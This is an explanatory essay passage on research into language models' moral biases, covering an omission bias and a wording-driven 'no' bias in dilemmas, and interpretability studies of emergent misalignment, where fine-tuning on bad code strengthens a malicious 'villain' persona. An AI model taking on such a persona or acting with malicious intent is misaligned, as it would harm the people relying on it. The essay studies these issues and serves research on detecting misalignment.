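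A change of circumstances can be as small as a change of wording. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to stop a treatment, and we ask a model either "Would you stop the treatment?" or "Would you continue it?" If the model answers "no" 70% of the time to either question, it stops the treatment in 30% of cases with the first wording and 70% with the second, an average of 50%. If people stop it half the time with either wording, a researcher who compared only the averages would report a perfect match.

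The numbers are invented, but Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) documented the bias in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to the preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, their first study compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set the best overall outcome against a moral rule.

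On average, the models were more altruistic than people when self-interest was at stake, and in the other dilemmas they had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. A second study with 490 people found the same omission bias. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse a model's decision even when the physical action stayed the same. Cheung and colleagues found no such tendency in people. According to PsyPost, both biases also appeared in the models' answers to more naturalistic dilemmas.

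The models' omission bias exaggerates a human trait, since people also prefer inaction. But the people in the study didn't show the bias towards "no". That bias favours opposite actions depending on the question, so it isn't a moral position. It may be a habit of answering that interferes with the model's judgement, but it would still affect anyone who acts on the answer.

The study measured answers and did not trace the bias to a mechanism. The bias might come from features like those researchers found in Gemma 3 27B, which favour the answer "no" by default when the model is asked about injected thoughts. There is no evidence yet that such features affect moral decisions.

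### Has anyone linked a strange mechanism to a change in values?

No study has yet linked an unusual way of computing, such as adding with circles, to a change in a model's values. The internal causes of bad behaviour that researchers have found in language models are representations of things people recognise, such as a villain or desperation.

But a persona direction only shows what the model represents. The steps by which training on a few thousand lines of bad code strengthens a villain persona are mostly unknown. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) starts to look for the parts involved. In every misaligned version it examined, three of the five highest-ranked attention heads were in the same places. Heads in the same place don't necessarily do the same job, and the paper tests that separately. The steps that strengthen the persona could turn out to be as unfamiliar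 as the ones for addition.

The methods may also favour familiar kinds of misalignment. Vetter and colleagues chose which features to test partly by whether their descriptions mentioned things like manipulation or mockery, although most of the features that had changed the most seemed unrelated to alignment. They also tested 50 random features from the same group in each of three models, and these almost never caused misalignment. Wang and colleagues chose features by their effects, which is fairer, but they defined misalignment as malicious intent or support for illegal or unethical acts. They also counted absurd answers as incoherent and replaced incoherent answers with new samples. This is reasonable, because a broken model isn't the same as a malicious one. But a model that had acquired a value no person holds could pass such a test, or have its strangest answers discarded before they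 were counted.
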